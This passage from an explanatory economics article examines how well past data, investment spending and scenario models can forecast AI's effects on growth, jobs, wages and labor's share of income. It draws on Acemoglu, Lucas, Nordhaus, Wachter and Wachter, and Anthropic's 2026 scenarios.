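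Hulten's theorem itself holds only for small changes. When AI makes a task cheaper, people do more of it or spend the savings elsewhere, and the formula ignores this. The table compares the formula with exact calculations, for Acemoglu's inputs and for an invented case in which AI makes half of all tasks 80 percent cheaper:

| | Acemoglu's inputs | Half of all tasks, 80% cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Hulten's formula | 0.66% | 40% |
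| Exact gain if tasks can't replace each other | 0.67% | 67% |
| Exact gain if each task keeps its share of spending | 0.72% | 124% |
| Exact gain if spending shifts toward cheaper tasks | 0.77% | 200% |

The last row uses an elasticity of substitution of 2, which means that when a task's relative price falls by 1 percent, people use about 2 percent more of it relative to other tasks. With Acemoglu's inputs, all four rows nearly agree, so he could safely ignore how people respond. In the invented case, the output gain ranges from 67 to 200 percent depending on how easily one task can replace another. Economists have no good estimate of this elasticity for tasks AI has not yet changed.

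## Forecasting a large disruption from past data

AI did very little of the work in the US economy from 1980 to 2025. Forecasts that use data from those years to predict what happens when AI can do most tasks have to extrapolate far beyond the observed range, where the relationships in the data may change.

Suppose an insurer pays people $40 to handle each claim. Between 2015 and 2025, the cost of handling a claim with software falls from $400 to $50, and the insurer keeps all its staff because people are still cheaper. A regression of its staff numbers on the cost of software gives a slope of zero. In 2026 the cost falls to $35, and the insurer can save $5 per claim by switching. The slope is correct for the earlier data, but a forecast based on it would wrongly show no change in staff. In a whole economy the change would be more gradual, because some tasks are cheaper to automate than others.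 But firms automate the easiest tasks first, so a slope estimated from the early years mostly reflects those tasks.

### Lucas's critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas gave another reason to distrust such forecasts. The patterns in economic data come from people's decisions, and people decide differently when their circumstances change. For example, high inflation used to go with low unemployment. A government that tried to use permanent inflation to keep unemployment low would lose the benefit once workers and firms expected the inflation and set wages accordingly.

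Lucas was writing about government policy, but the argument also applies to technology. Firms that automated a task in the past usually still needed people for other work, so automation caused little lasting unemployment. If AI could do the other work too, firms would have less reason to keep or rehire those people. Also, if firms now hold back on junior hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon, the same amount of AI use could go with much less hiring in 2027 than in 2017.

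AI's effect on wages could even change sign over time. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* summarizes a model by Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia in which AI improves by training on data that people produce as they work. At first, AI takes over tasks with plenty of data, and the economy needs more people for the rest, which protects wages. But doing those remaining tasks produces the data that AI needs to take them over, and wages eventually stagnate. A regression on the early years would find a positive effect on wages that would not hold later.

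The critique doesn't prove that any particular coefficient will change, and some economic relationships have lasted for decades. But a small standard error gives little assurance that a forecast will be accurate, because it measures uncertainty about the past slope and leaves out the chance that the slope will change. The same limitation applies to the US patent-shock estimates, which end in 2019.

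### Nordhaus's tests for a growth explosion

Past data could still contain early signs of a large change. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity* (Nordhaus, 2021) looked for signs that economic growth was about to accelerate without limit. The first version, published in 2015, concluded that "the Singularity is not near".

The tests come from a model in which labor and information capital, such as computers and software, produce the economy's output. Technology makes capital 10 percent more effective every year. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace labor with capital. If it is below 1, labor becomes a bottleneck and growth slows. If it is above 1, capital earns a growing share of income and growth keeps speeding up. With an elasticity of 1.25, growth accelerates sharply after about 70 years, and wage growth accelerates too.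 Capital eventually gets almost all the income, but the small amount left for labor is growing by 200 percent a year by year 80.

The working paper compared this model with US data that mostly ended between 2012 and 2015:

| Sign of an approaching explosion | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above 1 | Close to 1 | Unclear |
| Productivity growth speeding up | Peaked in the 1950s, then slowed | Negative |
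| Capital's share of income rising | Up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | Overall ratio falling slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Rising | Positive |
| Rapid productivity growth in industries that use computers, which official figures might miss | No broad sign of it | Negative |

Nordhaus defined a singularity as economic growth above 20 percent a year. In his model, growth reaches that rate when capital's share of income is about 80 percent. If the share keeps rising at its pace since 2000, it would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years.

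Capital's share has risen further since then. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, labor's share of output in the nonfarm business sector was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The remaining 47.2 percent roughly matches Nordhaus's definition of capital's share. At the old pace of 0.47 points a year, capital's share would reach 80 percent in about 70 years, around 2096, which is close to the date projected before the record low.

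A broader measure shows the same trend. Employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which they were less than half. Corporate profits were a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). AI may have contributed, but labor's share has been falling for decades, and GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalization among the causes.

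Productivity growth has also picked up since Nordhaus's tests, but only to its long-run average. Output per hour has grown 2.1 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle and 2.1 percent since 1947. In this model, an approaching growth explosion should have pushed it well above that average by now.

The economist Robin Hanson's blog post *Failed Singularity Model* helps explain a weakness in the tests. In the model, growth accelerates even though capital improves at a constant rate and the ease of replacing labor with capital (the elasticity of substitution) stays the same. AI that suddenly became able to do most office work would raise that elasticity. Data from before 2015 can't show whether this will happen, so the tests are good evidence against a growth explosion that builds up slowly but weak evidence against one that follows a breakthrough.

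### How long job figures would take to show a shift

Even if past data can't predict a disruption, new data might show one soon after it starts. How soon depends on the size of the effect and how noisy the job figures are.

Suppose AI begins to lower US job growth by d jobs a month. Monthly job growth also varies for other reasons, with a standard deviation of s. The average of n months then has a standard error of s/√n. For a result to be significant at the 5 percent level, it has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80 percent chance of getting such a result, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors larger still, which makes 2.8 in total. So:

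n = (2.8 × s / d)²

This assumes that the researcher knows exactly how fast jobs would have grown without AI and that each month's noise is independent of the previous month's.

A round figure for s is 100,000 jobs, though the real figure is somewhat lower in calm times. In 2019, monthly job growth ranged from around zero to more than 250,000, with a standard deviation of roughly 75,000. Sampling error could account for all of that variation. The bureau's 90 percent margin of error for a month's job growth has been about 130,000 in recent years, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 80,000.

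| Fall in monthly job growth | Months needed if s = 100,000 | Months needed if s = 75,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 11,000 (Goldman Sachs's June 2026 estimate of AI's net effect) | 648 | 364 |
| 20,000 (the largest loss that the ADP payroll figures support) | 196 | 110 |
| 25,000 | 125 | 71 |
| 50,000 | 31 | 18 |
| 100,000 | 8 | 4 |

Halving the number of jobs lost each month quadruples the time needed to detect the loss in the national total. A loss of 100,000 jobs a month would be detectable within a year, but a loss of 25,000 a month (300,000 a year) would take between six and ten years to detect. Even if Goldman Sachs's estimate is exactly right, confirming it from the national total would take at least 30 years.

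These waits are too short, because nobody knows how fast jobs would have grown without AI. Researchers have to estimate it from earlier months, which are just as noisy. If the baseline covers m months, the requirement becomes:

1/n = (d / (2.8 × s))² − 1/m

With a shift of 25,000, noise of 75,000 and the 108 months from 2011 to 2019 as the baseline, n is about 204 months, or 17 years. With a baseline of only five years, the right-hand side is negative, so no amount of later data would be enough. Extending the baseline further back doesn't help much, because job growth in the 1990s is a poor guide to what it would be now, with an older population and less immigration.

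Job growth also isn't independent from month to month. It stays low for months in a slowdown and high for months in a boom. If half of each month's surprise carries over into the next, the number of months needed triples, and the 71 months in the table become 212.

Revisions to the job counts are another problem. In August 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimates of job growth for that May and June by a combined 258,000. Such errors would matter less if they averaged out, but another revision removed about 403,000 jobs from the 2025 count. That came to 34,000 a month in the same direction all year, more than the shift of 25,000 a researcher might be looking for. The bureau corrects these errors once a year using tax records, and the correction for a given month can come almost two years later.

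The Bureau of Labor Statistics revises its productivity figures as well. It first put labor's share of output in early 2026 at 54.1 percent, the figure Indeed Hiring Lab reported, and had lowered it to 53.7 percent by June, according to Quartz (2026). That revision is almost as large as a year's change in Nordhaus's trend. The bureau also raised its estimate of productivity growth in that quarter from 0.3 to 0.8 percent. Earlier in the year, it had lowered its estimates of hours worked for six consecutive quarters but left output unchanged, which raised measured productivity growth.

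The United States has no unemployment rate for October 2025 because the Bureau of Labor Statistics didn't carry out its household survey that month, during the 43-day government shutdown. Employers supplied their October payroll numbers later. The Productivity Institute notes that the third-quarter productivity figures came two months late.

The gap has little effect on the calculation above, because the payroll series is complete and the unemployment series is missing only one level and two monthly changes. It affects studies that follow the same people from month to month more, such as those that measure how quickly unemployed people find jobs. October 2025 was also unusual for payrolls, because more than 150,000 federal workers left under a resignation program. A researcher who didn't know this might see a sudden loss of jobs three years after ChatGPT's release and attribute some of it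 to AI.

After 71 months the researcher would know that job growth had slowed by roughly 25,000 a month, but not whether AI was the cause. Tighter immigration rules, for example, could have caused the same slowdown.

### Inferring a boom from data center spending

Forecasters who don't want to wait can use data that depend on expectations. Companies build data centers years before they earn the money back, so their spending reflects what they expect AI to be worth. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) use a model to infer those expectations.

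The paper adds up capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which was $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. It expects $755 billion in 2026 and $1,090 billion in 2027. The 2025 figure is lower than the Federal Reserve's $412 billion, partly because the paper uses fiscal years for Microsoft and Oracle. The key assumption is that the companies invest until another dollar of equipment would just pay for itself. Under that assumption, a company whose technology becomes twice as productive wants twice as much equipment.

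Wachter and Wachter treat 2022 as a normal year, in which spending only replaced worn-out equipment. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, the companies had 155 / 0.25 = $620 billion of it. Now suppose productivity in the AI sector is multiplied by B. From 2024 to 2027, the companies have to replace one year's wear on the old stock ($155 billion), expand the stock to 620 × B, and replace three years' wear on the larger stock. Total spending over the four years is $2,452 billion, so:

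155 + 620 × (B − 1) + 3 × 155 × B = 2,452

This gives B = 2.7. The AI sector was about 3 percent of the economy before the boom, so making it 2.7 times as large adds about 5 percent to GDP. Acemoglu's task-based estimate for ten years is less than 1 percent.

The paper then assumes a 50 percent chance of another boom of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030:

| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | GDP added by 2030 | AI sector's share of output |
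|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.7% | 19.0% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58.2% | 38.7% |

Only the table's first row depends mainly on investment data. Wachter and Wachter chose 50 percent because it represents maximum uncertainty about a yes-or-no event, so the probabilities in the table are assumptions. Windfall Trust considers the moderate scenario the most useful for decisions and treats the other two as extreme cases.

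Even the estimate of 2.7 for B depends on money that the companies hadn't yet spent. About three quarters of the $2,452 billion is forecast spending for 2026 and 2027, and no company had given official guidance for 2027. If spending in 2027 matched 2026, B would be 2.4. If it fell back to the 2025 level, B would be 2.0, which would still be a boom.

The paper has no results for jobs or pay. It assumes that wages adjust without friction, so nobody becomes unemployed. It also fixes capital's share of income at one third however large the boom is, which rules out a fall in labor's share. A 5 percent gain in GDP could therefore come with higher or lower wages, and this method can't show which.

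### When investors are wrong

Investment reflects what companies expect, and companies can be wrong, as Wachter and Wachter acknowledge. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than customers turned out to need. The same method, applied to those years, would have forecast a boom in demand that didn't come.

A race could also push spending too high even if every company is right about the technology. If each of the five expects to win most of the market, together they are planning for more customers than exist. To test this, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company as if it were the only survivor. The implied boom ranges from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle, so each company seems to expect a large gain even on its own, though these expectations may be wrong. If only one or two survive, GDP would rise by less than the model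 predicts.

Bond prices seem to imply a different forecast. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so news of faster growth should raise interest rates. But *What Does the Market Really Think About AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) reports that long-term yields on US government bonds fell after AI announcements and stayed lower for weeks. Yields on corporate and inflation-protected bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation is probably not the reason. A companion paper, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), suggests that investors lowered their forecasts of consumption growth or saw less chance of an extreme outcome, such as a catastrophe or an economy without scarcity.

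In Wachter and Wachter's model, interest rates on completely safe bonds rise by up to about half a percentage point. They suggest that yields on actual government bonds could rise less, or even fall, because faster growth makes it easier for governments to repay their debts. Investors may also have expected even more from the new models than they delivered, in which case yields would fall on the day of a release even if investors still believed in a boom. So the bond evidence casts doubt on the boom but doesn't rule it out.

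Investment driven by mistaken optimism can still raise wages. Caballero (2026) models an economy in which high share prices cause a burst of investment in AI and later fall. If companies have built enough by then, the economy keeps a larger capital stock, and workers earn higher wages even though their share of income is lower. Wachter and Wachter make a similar point about American railroads. Companies abandoned about 63 percent of the track that existed at the 1916 peak, but only decades after the building boom, during which GDP per person nearly tripled.

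Computer chips don't last as long as railroad track. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, as Wachter and Wachter assume, only about a third would be left four years after spending stopped. Buildings and power connections would last longer. So the railroad comparison is more reassuring about the technology than about the equipment.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

In September 2026, the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published a model that includes jobs and wages. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) divides US workers into two groups. About 62 percent have cognitive jobs in management, the professions, sales and offices. The rest, such as electricians and cooks, do work that AI doesn't affect directly. In the model, when AI takes over cognitive tasks, employers need fewer cognitive workers, and some have to look for jobs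 in the other group.

The three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, that AI can affect 14 percent of tasks and that people use it for about a tenth of that work, so AI is involved in about 1.4 percent of all work. They differ in what happens by the start of 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
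| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
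| Wage in other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labor's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Korinek and colleagues say the scenarios aren't predictions and attach no probabilities to them. They also surveyed 10,980 US adults about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it. Putting each person's answers into the model gives a median result close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher and unemployment at 4.6 percent. This result reflects the expectations of the public, who have no special knowledge of 2030.

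The extreme scenario shows why a slope estimated from past data can mislead. In the modest scenario, AI is involved in 4 percent of all work by 2030 and raises unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points. Extending that result in a straight line to the extreme scenario, where AI is involved in 30 percent of work, predicts a rise of about 0.8 points, but the model gives 8.1. Part of the difference arises because the extreme scenario also assumes that AI replaces workers more often and creates no new tasks. A regression on data from the modest scenario could not have revealed those changes.

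The extreme scenario also undermines Nordhaus's date of 2100. In it, the economy grows 15 percent in the year to 2030, although capital's share of income is only 55 percent, well short of 80 percent. AI produces this growth by taking over tasks from labor in a few years, which Nordhaus's model doesn't include because it keeps the ease of substitution constant.

Some numbers in the scenarios still come from past data. How long displaced workers stay unemployed depends on how easily they move between the two groups. From 2010 to 2019, 19 percent of people who lost cognitive jobs and found new work took jobs in the other group. The modest scenario keeps this pattern. The other two make switching much harder, for two reasons. Managers and professionals switched only 10 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for sales and office workers, and many people would be looking for the same jobs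 at once. The model was meant to avoid Lucas's problem but still has it here, because Korinek and colleagues can't estimate how much harder switching would be until AI has displaced more people.

The wage results are less certain than the GDP results. The average wage in the extreme scenario depends on how easily the economy can add capital. The paper assumes an elasticity of 3, which makes the average wage 9.7 percent higher than without AI. If the elasticity is 1, the average wage is 9.2 percent lower, and if capital is unlimited at the current rate of return, it is 30.1 percent higher. GDP rises by at least 21 percent in all three cases, so a forecaster could be right about AI's abilities, its spread and its effect on GDP, and still get the direction of the average wage wrong.

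Whether cognitive workers mainly lose pay or jobs depends on how quickly wages adjust. In the extreme scenario, if wages adjust immediately, pay in cognitive jobs is 42 percent lower and unemployment among cognitive workers is 2.6 percent. If wages adjust very slowly, pay is 2.8 percent higher and unemployment is 24 percent.

Several of the model's simplifications could affect its results. It leaves out the further job losses that would follow if displaced workers cut their spending. It assumes that robots don't improve quickly, which protects the wages of electricians and cooks. It also assumes that AI speeds up research only a little, though Korinek and colleagues think the true effect is probably larger. Anthropic sells the technology that the paper models, but the assumptions are public, and anyone can change them in an online version.

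Korinek and colleagues describe AI's labor market effects so far as muted. They think this could mean either that the effects will stay small or that a much larger change has only just begun. Almost all the differences between the scenarios appear after 2027, so job figures up to then can't show which is right, however precise they are.

In the substantial scenario, about 1.4 million more people are unemployed by 2030, in a labor force of about 170 million. If all of that increase happened in 2028 and 2029, job growth would be about 57,000 a month lower. With noise of 75,000 and a known baseline, the formula for detecting a shift gives a detection time of about 14 months, which would be early 2029. If half of each month's surprise carried over to the next, detection would take until 2031. In the extreme scenario, the loss would be about 570,000 jobs a month, which would be obvious in the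 first month's figures, though the layoffs would already be happening by then.

AI use differs between the scenarios sooner than unemployment does. Under the paper's growth curves, AI would be involved in about 2.2 percent of all work at the start of 2028 in the modest scenario, 3.9 percent in the substantial one and 7.5 percent in the extreme one. But researchers could hardly distinguish 2.2 from 3.9 percent using current surveys, because the surveys' estimates of business AI use already differ widely.
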